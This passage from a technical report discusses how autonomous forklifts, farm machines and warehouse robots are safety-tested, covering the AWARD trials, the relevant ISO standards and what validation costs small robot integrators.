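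The tests repeated each chosen scenario about 20 times. Twenty successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 14%, so tests on this scale can reveal performance limits but cannot show that a vehicle meets a strict acceptance criterion.

Few regulations state how much room such vehicles must leave, so the team set its own pass criteria. It drew on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the EU regulation on automated driving and the walking speed of 1.6 m/s that machinery engineers use. For instance, a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle should brake smoothly, stop about two metres away and never lose track of the obstacle for more than 0.2 seconds.

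A rain plant about 80 metres long produced 20 to 100 mm of rain an hour. Real storms can exceed that rate, but usually only for a few minutes. The proving ground could not produce snow, so the team tested the baggage tractor in simulated snow, using the same driving software. They ran no physical tests below freezing.

| Vehicle | Test speed | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Forklift | 10 km/h | Missed objects 29 and 39 cm high; hit or nearly hit pedestrians coming from the side |
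| Kamag transporter, which carries containers between a factory and a logistics hub | 20 km/h | Missed a pallet 14.4 cm high; kept making emergency stops in rain |
| EZTow baggage tractor | 15 km/h | Braked too gently for people stepping out from the side; had small blind spots |
| EZTug port tractor | 20 km/h | Detected objects 32 and 43 cm high only at close range; missed vehicles from the side at a roundabout |

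Kivikangas and colleagues judged all four vehicles good enough for further tests at their operating sites, but only under human supervision.

### What a fault analysis would have missed

AWARD had also carried out a conventional hazard analysis, which assigned collisions with pedestrians level C on the car industry's scale from A to D. A transporter whose collision-avoidance system meets that level could still drive into a pallet, because its sensors can miss the pallet without any part failing. The transporter made an emergency stop for an object 44 cm high but slowed gently for one of 60 cm. The danger therefore depends on the height of the object in the road, which is a triggering condition, not a fault.

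Heavy rain was a triggering condition for the opposite problem, false detections. Several vehicles detected the rain as small obstacles and braked so often that the team had to abandon many scenarios. On the baggage tractor, water also collected on the sensor rack faster than it drained. The transporter worked in the rain only when reversing, because its rear sensors were better sheltered.

The transporter's poor results came from a missing rain filter in its software. This case is harder to classify. It was an ordinary systematic fault if the specification required the filter and somebody forgot to install it, but an insufficiency of specification if nobody had specified a filter for this vehicle.

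The simulation did not reproduce the water on the sensor rack, because the model left out the design of the sensor housing, but it did reveal a different danger. In one scenario, the baggage tractor turned right with a fully loaded trailer while a pedestrian started to cross 2.5 metres ahead. The tractor hit the pedestrian in dry weather and in light rain. In heavy rain and snow it stopped in time because sensor disturbance had already slowed it down, so testing only the worst weather would have missed the collision.

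The forklift's hits and near misses came partly from the shape of its protected zone. The forklift braked hard when something entered this zone, which was probably no wider than the forklift, but did not slow down for people just outside it. Nearby workers could not tell whether the forklift had detected them until it was very close. Kivikangas and colleagues recommend a larger outer zone in which the forklift slows down, which would also stop hard braking from shifting the load.

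*Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) models a farm robot, its sensors and the people around it, so that developers can compare the benefits of a better detector and a more elaborate warning system. A warning is less effective for someone who is wearing ear protection or cannot get out of the way.

### Whether the baggage tractor can stop in time

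The baggage tractor was the closest of the four to a finished product, and it completed all its scenarios satisfactorily. The researchers still found a problem when they compared its braking with the speed of a pedestrian. The tractor drives at 15 km/h, or 4.17 m/s, and the calculation allows a margin of 1.35 metres between a detected pedestrian and the tractor's path. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s crosses that margin in

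1.35 / 1.6 = 0.84 seconds

The tractor takes 0.3 seconds to react, which leaves 0.54 seconds for braking. To stop in that time, it would have to brake at 4.17 / 0.54, or about 7.7 m/s². In the test it took two seconds to stop, so it averaged only about 2.5 m/s² after the reaction time. A pedestrian covers 3.2 metres in two seconds, so a margin of 1.35 metres is much too small by the reasoning behind the robot separation formula.

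Kivikangas and colleagues calculate a lower required deceleration of a little over 4 m/s². This appears to be a mistake, since even a tractor that reacted instantly would need 4.9 m/s². To achieve an average deceleration of 4 m/s², they recommend raising the maximum from 3.5 to about 5.6 m/s². The tractor would then stop in about 1.3 seconds, during which the pedestrian would walk 2.1 metres. As an alternative, they suggest widening the side zone by about 10 cm, but this would gain only 0.06 seconds.

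They also suggest slowing down near people, which would help more. With the stronger brakes, a tractor travelling at just under 8 km/h could stop within the 0.84 seconds. The Kamag transporter already slows to 5 km/h when an object is within 1.2 metres of its side.

The calculation describes a worst case. Even with its present braking, the tractor needs just under five metres to stop, so it would not hit a pedestrian who steps out farther ahead. But the example shows that a machine can react three times as fast as a person, with every part working, and still be unable to stop in time. A human driver might have noticed the pedestrian walking towards the road and slowed down earlier. The AWARD vehicles only checked whether something was inside their zones, because software for tracking moving objects was not yet reliable enough.

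### The standards for driverless trucks and farm machines

ISO 3691-4, last revised in 2023, is the safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, which include automated forklifts and many mobile warehouse robots. It assigns a Performance Level (PL) to each safety function and requires PL d for detecting people. It also specifies how to prepare the site, for example by leaving half a metre of clear space on each side of the truck's path. Where there is less space, the truck needs further safeguards, such as a very low speed.

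To test person detection, an engineer puts two cylinders in the truck's path. One is 20 cm in diameter and lies on the floor. The other stands upright and is 7 cm in diameter, about as thick as a lower leg. A truck could pass this test and still miss the AWARD pallet, which is lower than the horizontal cylinder. The AWARD forklift might well fail the test, because it missed taller objects.

The 2024 edition of ISO 18497, the standard for automated farm machines, has four parts. The table matches these parts and ISO 3691-4 to the steps of the SOTIF process.

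| Standard | Main subject | Closest SOTIF step | What SOTIF would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 3691-4 | Person detection, braking and site preparation for trucks | Setting the ODD and verifying the sensors | A search for conditions in which detection fails |
| ISO 18497-1 | Design principles and vocabulary | Specification and design | An acceptance criterion for the remaining risk |
| ISO 18497-2 | Protection from obstacles | Changing the function to reduce risk | An analysis of why the protection might miss somebody |
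| ISO 18497-3 | Autonomous operating zones | Restricting the ODD | Limits on weather, dust, light and crop height as well as place |
| ISO 18497-4 | Verification and validation | Testing known hazardous scenarios | An estimate of the risk from unknown scenarios |

Unlike ISO 21448, both standards specify a physical object that every machine must detect. This makes results comparable, but a machine may handle the standard object well and real people badly. The obstacle in ISO 18497 represents a seated person. Piovaccari and colleagues describe two national test programmes that use it differently. Japanese testers place it in front of and behind a tractor to represent both people and objects. French testers use it to represent objects, but test whether machines detect people with a heated child dummy, standing or lying in the field.

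The French programme also places the obstacle in a chamber with artificial fog and rain. Before each of these tests, the testers run the system in the same weather without the obstacle. The Kamag transporter would have failed this check because it stopped for rain. The check is worth copying for robots, since a detector that always reports an obstacle would otherwise get a perfect score.

### What it takes to show that a machine detects people

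Manufacturers doubt that the tests in ISO 18497 are sufficient. In early 2024, the German machinery association VDMA held a workshop with the Agricultural Industry Electronics Foundation (AEF), an industry body that works on compatibility between farm machines. According to *Agricultural Industry Initiatives on Autonomy* (Happich, Grever and Schöning, 2025), the participants concluded that the existing specifications were insufficient for putting autonomous machines on the market safely.

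VDMA then set up a working group on tests for sensors that detect people. Its members are comparing existing standards and consider IEC TS 62998 more useful for outdoor work than IEC 61496, which mostly covers indoor industrial uses. They are also listing field conditions that affect detection, such as crop, soil and terrain. Dry straw creates dust, while damp fields produce mud, droplets and fog, so a sensor that works in one may fail in the other. The group wants to publish its results at least as an ISO technical specification.

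An AEF team is working on how autonomous tractors and implements from different companies can operate together. Robot integrators face much the same problem when they combine an arm, a gripper and a camera from three suppliers.

Germany's occupational-safety bodies agreed a common position in July 2025 through KAN, the commission that represents their interests in standardisation. KAN's *Driverless* (2025) reports that they still find the international standards unsatisfactory and set out four principles:

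- Manufacturers must define danger zones comprehensively, and assume that the public can enter them and that other machines may drive into them.
- The machine must detect people reliably enough, including children and people with impairments.
- These requirements apply to the tractor and its implement together.
- Test figures must represent adults and children who are standing, kneeling or lying down in everyday clothes.

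KAN's position (2025) explicitly covers machines that use AI. KAN does not oppose driverless machines. At least half of all accidents with manually operated farm machinery happen when people climb on or off, and driverless machines avoid most of these accidents. But KAN's experts consider the detection in current driver-assistance systems too weak to protect people. Testing with a kneeling figure would also have been useful for the robot that hit the crouching worker.

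A British test from the same year shows how far practice is from these demands. ARRNet's *HRI* (2025), from the Agri-Robotics Regulatory Network, describes how to measure whether a farm robot detects people. The robot stands still while people, dummies and objects such as trolleys appear at different distances and angles. Some of the people carry boxes or are partly hidden. An observer records whether the robot signals each detection, and calculates

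detection rate = successful detections / total trials

The test is inexpensive and easy to repeat, and a robot has to take it before the tests of stopping. However, the procedure sets no minimum detection rate or number of trials. The dummies are standing figures between 1.6 and 1.8 metres tall, so the test does not cover children or kneeling workers. The ground is firm and dry, and the light for camera systems ranges from 100 to 1,000 lux, far below full daylight. A robot that scored 100% could still miss a child in low sun. A single overall rate can also hide a weakness, so it helps that ARRNet asks testers to report the rate for each scenario too.

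### Describing a field that changes

A harvester changes the field as it works, whereas a car leaves the road largely unchanged. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a category for the farming process to the usual description of an ODD. Engineers use it to record a starting condition, an event and the resulting condition. For example, the crop height may fall from 70 cm to 20 cm when the cutter bar passes.

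The framework also excludes from the ODD any item that the engineers do not mention. When they mention an item, the ODD includes every variety of it unless they add a restriction, so "tractor" covers all tractors until they narrow it to a particular model.

The engineers then write scenarios, compare them with the ODD and correct whichever is wrong. Felske and colleagues demonstrate this with an imaginary tractor that loosens soil anywhere in Europe, day and night, in dry weather. They limit the slope to 10% after considering a scenario in the foothills of the Alps, and exclude snow and frozen ground after considering a winter scenario. After two rounds of changes, the ODD covers only German fields, one model of tractor and one implement.

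In another scenario, a very tall person is at the edge of the field. The imaginary software might mistake anyone two metres or taller for a tree, so Felske and colleagues exclude such people from the ODD. The example is only an illustration, but it shows how developers can use an ODD to exclude problems they haven't solved. A farmer can enforce a limit on steep fields by keeping the tractor off them, but has no way to keep tall walkers off a footpath. A warehouse ODD that excluded crouching workers would have the same flaw.

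The process category is more useful for robots. As the warehouse robot stacks cartons, it builds a wall that can hide a worker from the robot's scanner. If the ODD lists stack height as something that changes during the task, testers have a reason to check person detection both before and after the robot builds the stack.

### A drone that extends a forwarder's view

AGRARSENSE, the EU project behind the driverless forwarder and the drone that would spot people hidden by the terrain, ran from January 2023 to February 2026. At the worksite Mohamad and colleagues describe, the forwarder would work alongside harvesting machines operated by people.

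In SOTIF terms, the forwarder's limited view is a performance insufficiency, and the drone is a system modification that reduces it. But tree cover can block the drone's view, and forests often have poor radio connections. The forwarder would need to stop or slow down whenever the drone's data failed to arrive, rather than treat missing data as a sign that nobody was there.

By the end of 2024, the project was preparing field tests of an autonomous timber shuttle, according to *Smart, digitalized components and systems for data-based Agriculture and Forestry*, a progress report on CORDIS, the EU's research website. The safety results published since then come from simulation. In *Digital Solutions for Forestry*, Saloniemi (2026) presents 50 runs in a digital copy of a forest in northern Sweden. A simulated person appeared in the shuttle's path as it drove at about 5 km/h in clear daylight.

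The shuttle's trained detector missed nobody in 50 runs. On average, the stop command came 73 milliseconds after detection and the shuttle stopped 12.1 metres from the person. The researchers linked the tests to one safety goal and three safety performance indicators (SPIs), much as UL 4600 would require. Still, 50 runs without a miss are compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 6%, even in good weather, and the average distance does not show how close the shuttle came in its worst run.

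All of this used cameras on the shuttle. The project flew drones to map the forest for the simulation, but Saloniemi reports no results for a drone used as a safety sensor, so it remains unknown whether the original idea works.

The researchers also compared the simulated camera with a real one. The colours matched acceptably in most seasons but not in autumn, because the virtual trees did not change colour and lose their leaves realistically, and the researchers later improved the trees. A robot maker who tests a policy in a simulated warehouse would need to make similar comparisons, for instance with shiny packaging or low sun.

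### How much carries over to arms and legged robots

The navigation results apply well to the warehouse robot's driving base. The base may also encounter a pallet below its sensors' view, a worker stepping out from between racks, or dirt on a lens. A robot maker could copy most of the AWARD procedure, including the ratings, the repeated runs and the pass marks set in advance. The base is lighter and slower than a baggage tractor, so it needs less distance to stop, but the calculation is the same.

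Legged robots can use some of these methods while they walk. *Autonomous Forest Inventory with Legged Robots* (2024) describes seven missions in Finnish and British forests, with a safety operator following each robot. The researchers measured the distance and time between operator interventions, as developers of self-driving cars do. Operators intervened when a robot was heading for a dead end as well as when it might hit something, so these measurements reflect autonomy more than safety.

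The evidence is weaker for learned policies because none of the tests had a trained model choosing the machine's movements. The AWARD vehicles followed set routes and braked when something entered a zone, and AGRARSENSE used a trained model only to detect people.

None of the tests involved anything comparable to grasping. The AWARD forklift's intended tasks included picking up and placing metal box pallets, but the team tested only its driving and obstacle detection. The nearest equivalent to a carton slipping from a gripper is the load that shifted when the forklift braked. *Technical design requirements of a safety reasoning module* examines how a module like the one de Koning proposed could reduce risk while a tree harvester feeds a log through its machinery for inspection. This process is closer to a robot arm's work than driving is, although a harvester grips one kind of object in one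 way.

The tests also don't cover intentional contact, because every test counts touching a person as a failure. That criterion is right for a forklift but doesn't help assess a robot that hands someone a carton. The vehicle tests don't cover balance either, because a wheeled machine, unlike a legged one, can stop without having to keep itself upright.

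## Validation costs for small fleets and many integrators

The cost of showing that a design is safe hardly depends on how many copies are sold. A car maker can spread that cost over a long production run, while an integrator may have to recover it from a handful of installations that all differ. A ten-person company that installs robot arms can't pay for a proving ground with artificial rain. EU projects, industry associations and public bodies carried out most of the tests on forklifts and farm machines.

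### Fleet sizes and test hours

Robotaxi companies gather evidence quickly. Autonomous vehicles covered more than nine million test miles on California's public roads in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). That total excludes simulation and private tracks. Waymo reports driving over four million miles a week.

If Waymo's cars average 20 mph, which is plausible for city traffic, they drive about 200,000 hours a week to cover four million miles. The 50 warehouse robots need a year to work that many hours. Supporting a limit of one injury per million hours takes three million injury-free hours, which Waymo's cars would accumulate in 15 weeks and the warehouse fleet in 15 years. The gap may soon widen, as Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cites a report that Waymo wants to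 expand fivefold from about 4,000 cars.

The warehouse fleet may never reach three million hours. If its maker retrains the policy every three months and the count restarts, the fleet runs each version for at most 50,000 hours. Even with no injuries, 50,000 hours would show only that the rate is below 60 per million hours, about twice the American warehouse rate. Reaching three million hours in three months would take 3,000 robots of the same design.

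The robot industry as a whole logs plenty of operating hours. Companies sold 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). If each worked 4,000 hours a year, together they would log three million hours in just over two days. But these robots come from many makers, and hours worked by one design are weak evidence about another. The International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) counts 944 makers of service robots, 80% of which have at most 500 employees.

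Industrial robots are more numerous still. Five million are in use, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, but integrators spread them across many different installations. Stieler (2026), in *Report finds that while 500k+ robots were installed last year*, describes a consultancy's database of 4,296 integrators, machine builders and distributors. Of the roughly 3,400 with staff figures, 54% employ fewer than 50 people and 5% more than 1,000. The database misses many small Chinese firms without websites, so the true share of small firms is probably higher.

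*Integrators and Robot Adoption* (Békés, Bonfiglioli and colleagues, 2025) uses Hungarian tax records to track who bought from whom between 2015 and 2021. It identifies 352 integrators and 15,626 purchases from them, or about six a year for each integrator, though some of these purchases may have been other equipment. In a sample of 3,762 companies that adopted robots, 95% bought through an integrator, and more than a third made only one purchase in seven years. An integrator therefore can't count on reusing its validation evidence for a second installation at the same site.

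### How car makers divide the work

Car makers buy many of their sensors and much of their software from suppliers, so the automotive standards also cover how companies share safety work. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), has separate headings for two arrangements that engineers already knew from ISO 26262.

In distributed development, a supplier builds a part for a particular vehicle. The supplier and the car maker agree in writing on who analyses which hazards, who runs which tests and what results they exchange.

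An element out of context is a part that a supplier develops without knowing which vehicle it will go into. The supplier assumes how buyers will use the part, designs and tests it on that basis, and states the assumptions when it sells the part. The buyer has to check each assumption against the real vehicle. If one is false, the buyer must change the vehicle, get the part changed or show that the difference doesn't matter.

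ISO notes that vibration where a sensor is mounted can make its readings noisy, and that the optical properties of a windscreen affect the camera behind it. A camera supplier can't test every windscreen, so it has to state which properties it assumed.

A general-purpose vision-language-action model (VLA) is an element out of context, since its supplier can't know every robot or building in which customers will use it. Supplying models this way could work well for robots, but a small integrator may struggle to check the supplier's assumptions. A car maker has specialists to do this and buys enough parts to insist on seeing the evidence, while an integrator with 20 employees may be buying one robot.

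### How an assumption gets lost

The table follows one assumption through a hypothetical installation.

| Company | What it does | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Tests the policy only with nobody within 1 m of the pallet | The 1 m limit and the reason for it |
| Robot maker | Sets the scanner to stop the arm when anyone comes within 1 m | The scanner setting, without the reason |
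| Integrator | Finds that the robot keeps stopping beside a packing bench, so slows the arm and reduces the distance to 60 cm | A working installation and a manual |
| Site owner | Stores tape under the bench, so workers crouch 70 cm from the pallet | – |

The integrator calculated correctly that the slower arm would stop before it touched anyone. But the 1 m limit had also kept people out of the camera images, and the policy had never been tested on images with people in them. With a crouching worker in view, the policy sets a carton down half over the edge of the stack, and it falls on the worker. The robot maker lost the assumption that no one would be in view when it turned a statement about test conditions into a number in a settings menu.

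Passing on the reason with the setting would have taken almost no effort. A useful entry would state the assumption, why it matters, how to check it on site and whom to ask before changing it. Longer lists are not always better, because a small integrator is unlikely to check all 200 assumptions on a list, even if handing them over may protect the supplier from blame.

Farm-machine makers have a similar problem with tractors and the implements they pull. Happich and colleagues list how to divide responsibility and liability between tractor and implement as an open question, and call for joint risk assessments and a "responsibility map". Li and colleagues warn that risks can emerge at the boundaries between teams even within one company, for example when a strong model goes into use without enough monitoring.

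Li and colleagues also recommend learned robots to small companies because staff can quickly teach them a new job when someone is absent. A site owner whose staff teach a robot a new job becomes a developer too, and the companies that supplied the robot may never hear about the new task.

### Cheaper ways to gather evidence

Staged release under supervision can save the most time if the supervisors count events that happen more often than injuries. The table uses the earlier limit of one dangerous arm movement per 20,000 hours and the assumption that one person, paid €30 an hour, can watch ten robots.

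| What must not happen during the test | Hours needed | Three robots | Fifty robots | Supervision cost for fifty robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An injury | 3,000,000 | 250 years | 15 years | €9 million |
| A dangerous arm movement | 60,000 | 5 years | Under 4 months | €180,000 |
| A dangerous arm movement, where a separate safeguard stops 19 in 20 | 3,000 | 3 months | Under a week | €9,000 |

A €9 million test would cost €90 per car across 100,000 cars, but it costs €180,000 per robot across 50 robots. The 3,000-hour test costs €180 per robot for the 50-robot fleet. An integrator with three robots would pay about €10,000 per robot, because its supervisor has only three to watch. That is expensive but feasible, unlike a test that takes 250 years.

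A small integrator can't measure how often a dangerous movement injures someone or how often the safeguard works, so it needs those figures from the robot maker. Supervisors must record every time they step in and count each case where the movement would otherwise have been dangerous. If they don't, the test measures how safe the robot is with a supervisor present.

Li and colleagues favour staged deployment and narrow first uses because they think companies can apply what they learn to broader uses. They also expect systems with clear operating limits to be easier to validate. These are a panel's views rather than measurements of savings.

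A narrower operational design domain (ODD) reduces the number of scenarios to test, but it doesn't reduce the three million hours, which depend only on the injury limit and the confidence required. Narrowing the ODD saves more when it removes a hazard altogether. If the robot never lifts a carton above knee height, its maker needs far less evidence about cartons falling on people, but fewer customers will want the robot.

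Simulation can produce test hours at low cost. A thousand simulated robots running in real time would complete three million hours in 125 days. Those hours can support an estimate of the injury rate only if the simulator reproduces whatever causes the injuries, and the AWARD simulation left out the water that collected on the baggage tractor's sensors. Simulated runs are therefore better for finding dangerous scenarios than for adding to the hours behind that estimate.

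For robots that learn by trial and error, *We know how to build smarter robots* (Kolhar, 2026) recommends replacing lists of test cases with large numbers of random simulations, deliberately difficult environments and formal limits on what a policy may do. Kolhar is a test engineer at Figure AI but was writing in a personal capacity. Because the simulations would use the same techniques as training, a policy that learned with unrealistic simulated cardboard could pass a test that has the same flaw.

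A robot maker could build the simulated robot once and check it against the real one. Each integrator would then add only its site layout and repeat a sample of the runs there. If the real arm drops cartons that the simulated arm holds, the integrator should discard the simulated results for that hazard.

Companies could also share scenarios and incident data, but they would need common definitions. In early 2026, the California DMV proposed defining hard braking as a loss of at least 3 m/s of speed while decelerating at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second. Reports of these events would help replace counts of how often a safety driver took over, which the department says were never designed for comparing companies. A robot equivalent might be a stop triggered by a scanner while the arm is moving towards a person faster than a stated speed.

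The German working group on farm sensors is evidence that competing manufacturers will develop test methods together, but not that they will share accident records, which are more embarrassing and could lead to lawsuits.

Li and colleagues suggest federated learning for sensitive data. Each site trains the model on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the model's weights, so the sites don't share images. Federated learning may improve the robots while adding to the testing, because every combined update is a new policy that needs validation. Kolhar also warns that one manipulated contribution could plant a hidden fault in the whole fleet.

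Public test facilities give small firms access to expertise they couldn't afford to employ. agrifoodTEF is a European network of such facilities for farming and food technology. Its *Simulation-based Testing for Automated Agricultural Machines* describes a service in Sweden that draws on the car-testing experience of the AstaZero proving ground. Engineers build scenarios for a customer's machine, including obstacle detection and emergency stops, and work remotely or at the customer's premises.

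The service is meant to help machines comply with ISO 18497 and to extend their ODD, which would give the customer a larger market. The description includes no price. It also includes no comparison between simulated and field results, so it is unclear how much testing the service can replace. Because the engineers tailor the scenarios, one customer's results may be of little use to another.

### When hours from different sites can be added

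Waymo publishes its results by city as well as in total. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rates are much closer, at 0.67 and 0.56. This is encouraging for using evidence from one place in another, although a comparison this precise took more than 80 million miles of Waymo driving in each area. Waymo's rates also still vary between cities, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles.

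Robot makers would have far less data for each site. Ten warehouses with 300,000 injury-free hours each give a combined upper bound of one injury per million hours, but the bound for any single warehouse is ten. If nine of the warehouses were perfectly safe and the tenth had ten injuries per million hours, the average would still be one. Before adding the hours together, a maker should show that the sites are similar in:

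- the version of the policy, the safety settings and the gripper
- the positions of the cameras and other sensors
- the tasks and loads
- how many people come near the robot, how close they come and in what postures
- the light, floor and layout
- how staff and sensors record incidents

Sites need to match only in the respects that matter to the hazard being assessed. If sites have similar aisles but different cartons, their driving hours can be added together, but their evidence about stacking can't. As in the earlier example of the cleaners, only the hours when someone is near the robots should count.

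A short supervised period at a new site can reveal a large difference. If the robots made one dangerous movement per 2,000 hours at the earlier sites, three in the first 1,000 hours at the new site would be a warning, since three or more would occur less than 2% of the time if the rate were the same. The integrator should then stop relying on the earlier hours until it finds the cause.

### How much evidence to ask of a small firm

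ISO 21448 is for vehicles in series production, and a company that builds six different installations a year can't repeat a car maker's validation programme for each. If customers or regulators required this, many integrators would have to stop using learned policies. Their customers would also lose out, and Békés and colleagues found that companies buying through integrators are generally smaller than those importing robots directly. Innovation might also slow. According to Happich and colleagues, small and medium-sized companies, start-ups and research projects presented most autonomous farm machines for over a decade while the large manufacturers held back.

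However, much of the cost comes from the injury limit rather than the automotive method. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison average 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 75 per million hours at 20 mph. The warehouse limit of one injury per million hours is far stricter. ISO 21448 doesn't prescribe that limit, and a small firm can do much of the remaining work, such as searching for triggering conditions, without a large fleet.

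Lower speeds justify lighter evidence for some hazards. A 200 kg robot moving at 1.5 m/s has 225 joules of kinetic energy, while a two-tonne car at 50 km/h has more than 800 times as much. But speed is a poor guide to the danger from a box cutter, a falling carton or a robot that pins someone against a rack. A low price doesn't mean low risk either. Kolhar notes that anyone can buy a humanoid for $14,000 without a safety certification, and such a robot could fall on a child even when walking slowly.

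The evidence required should depend on the hazard, not the size of the firm, because a falling carton does the same harm whoever installed the robot. Small firms can do less of the work if the robot maker does more. The maker sells the same robot to many integrators, so it can afford to test the policy, brakes and safeguards thoroughly. The integrator would check the maker's assumptions, measure stopping distances on site, test the robot with dummies in awkward postures and supervise the first weeks of work.

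This division fails when an integrator wants a learned policy for a one-off task that the maker never tested, because the integrator has nobody to share the validation cost with. Li and colleagues acknowledge that conventional methods are sometimes the better choice. For a single unusual job, a programmed arm behind a fence may be better than a learned policy.
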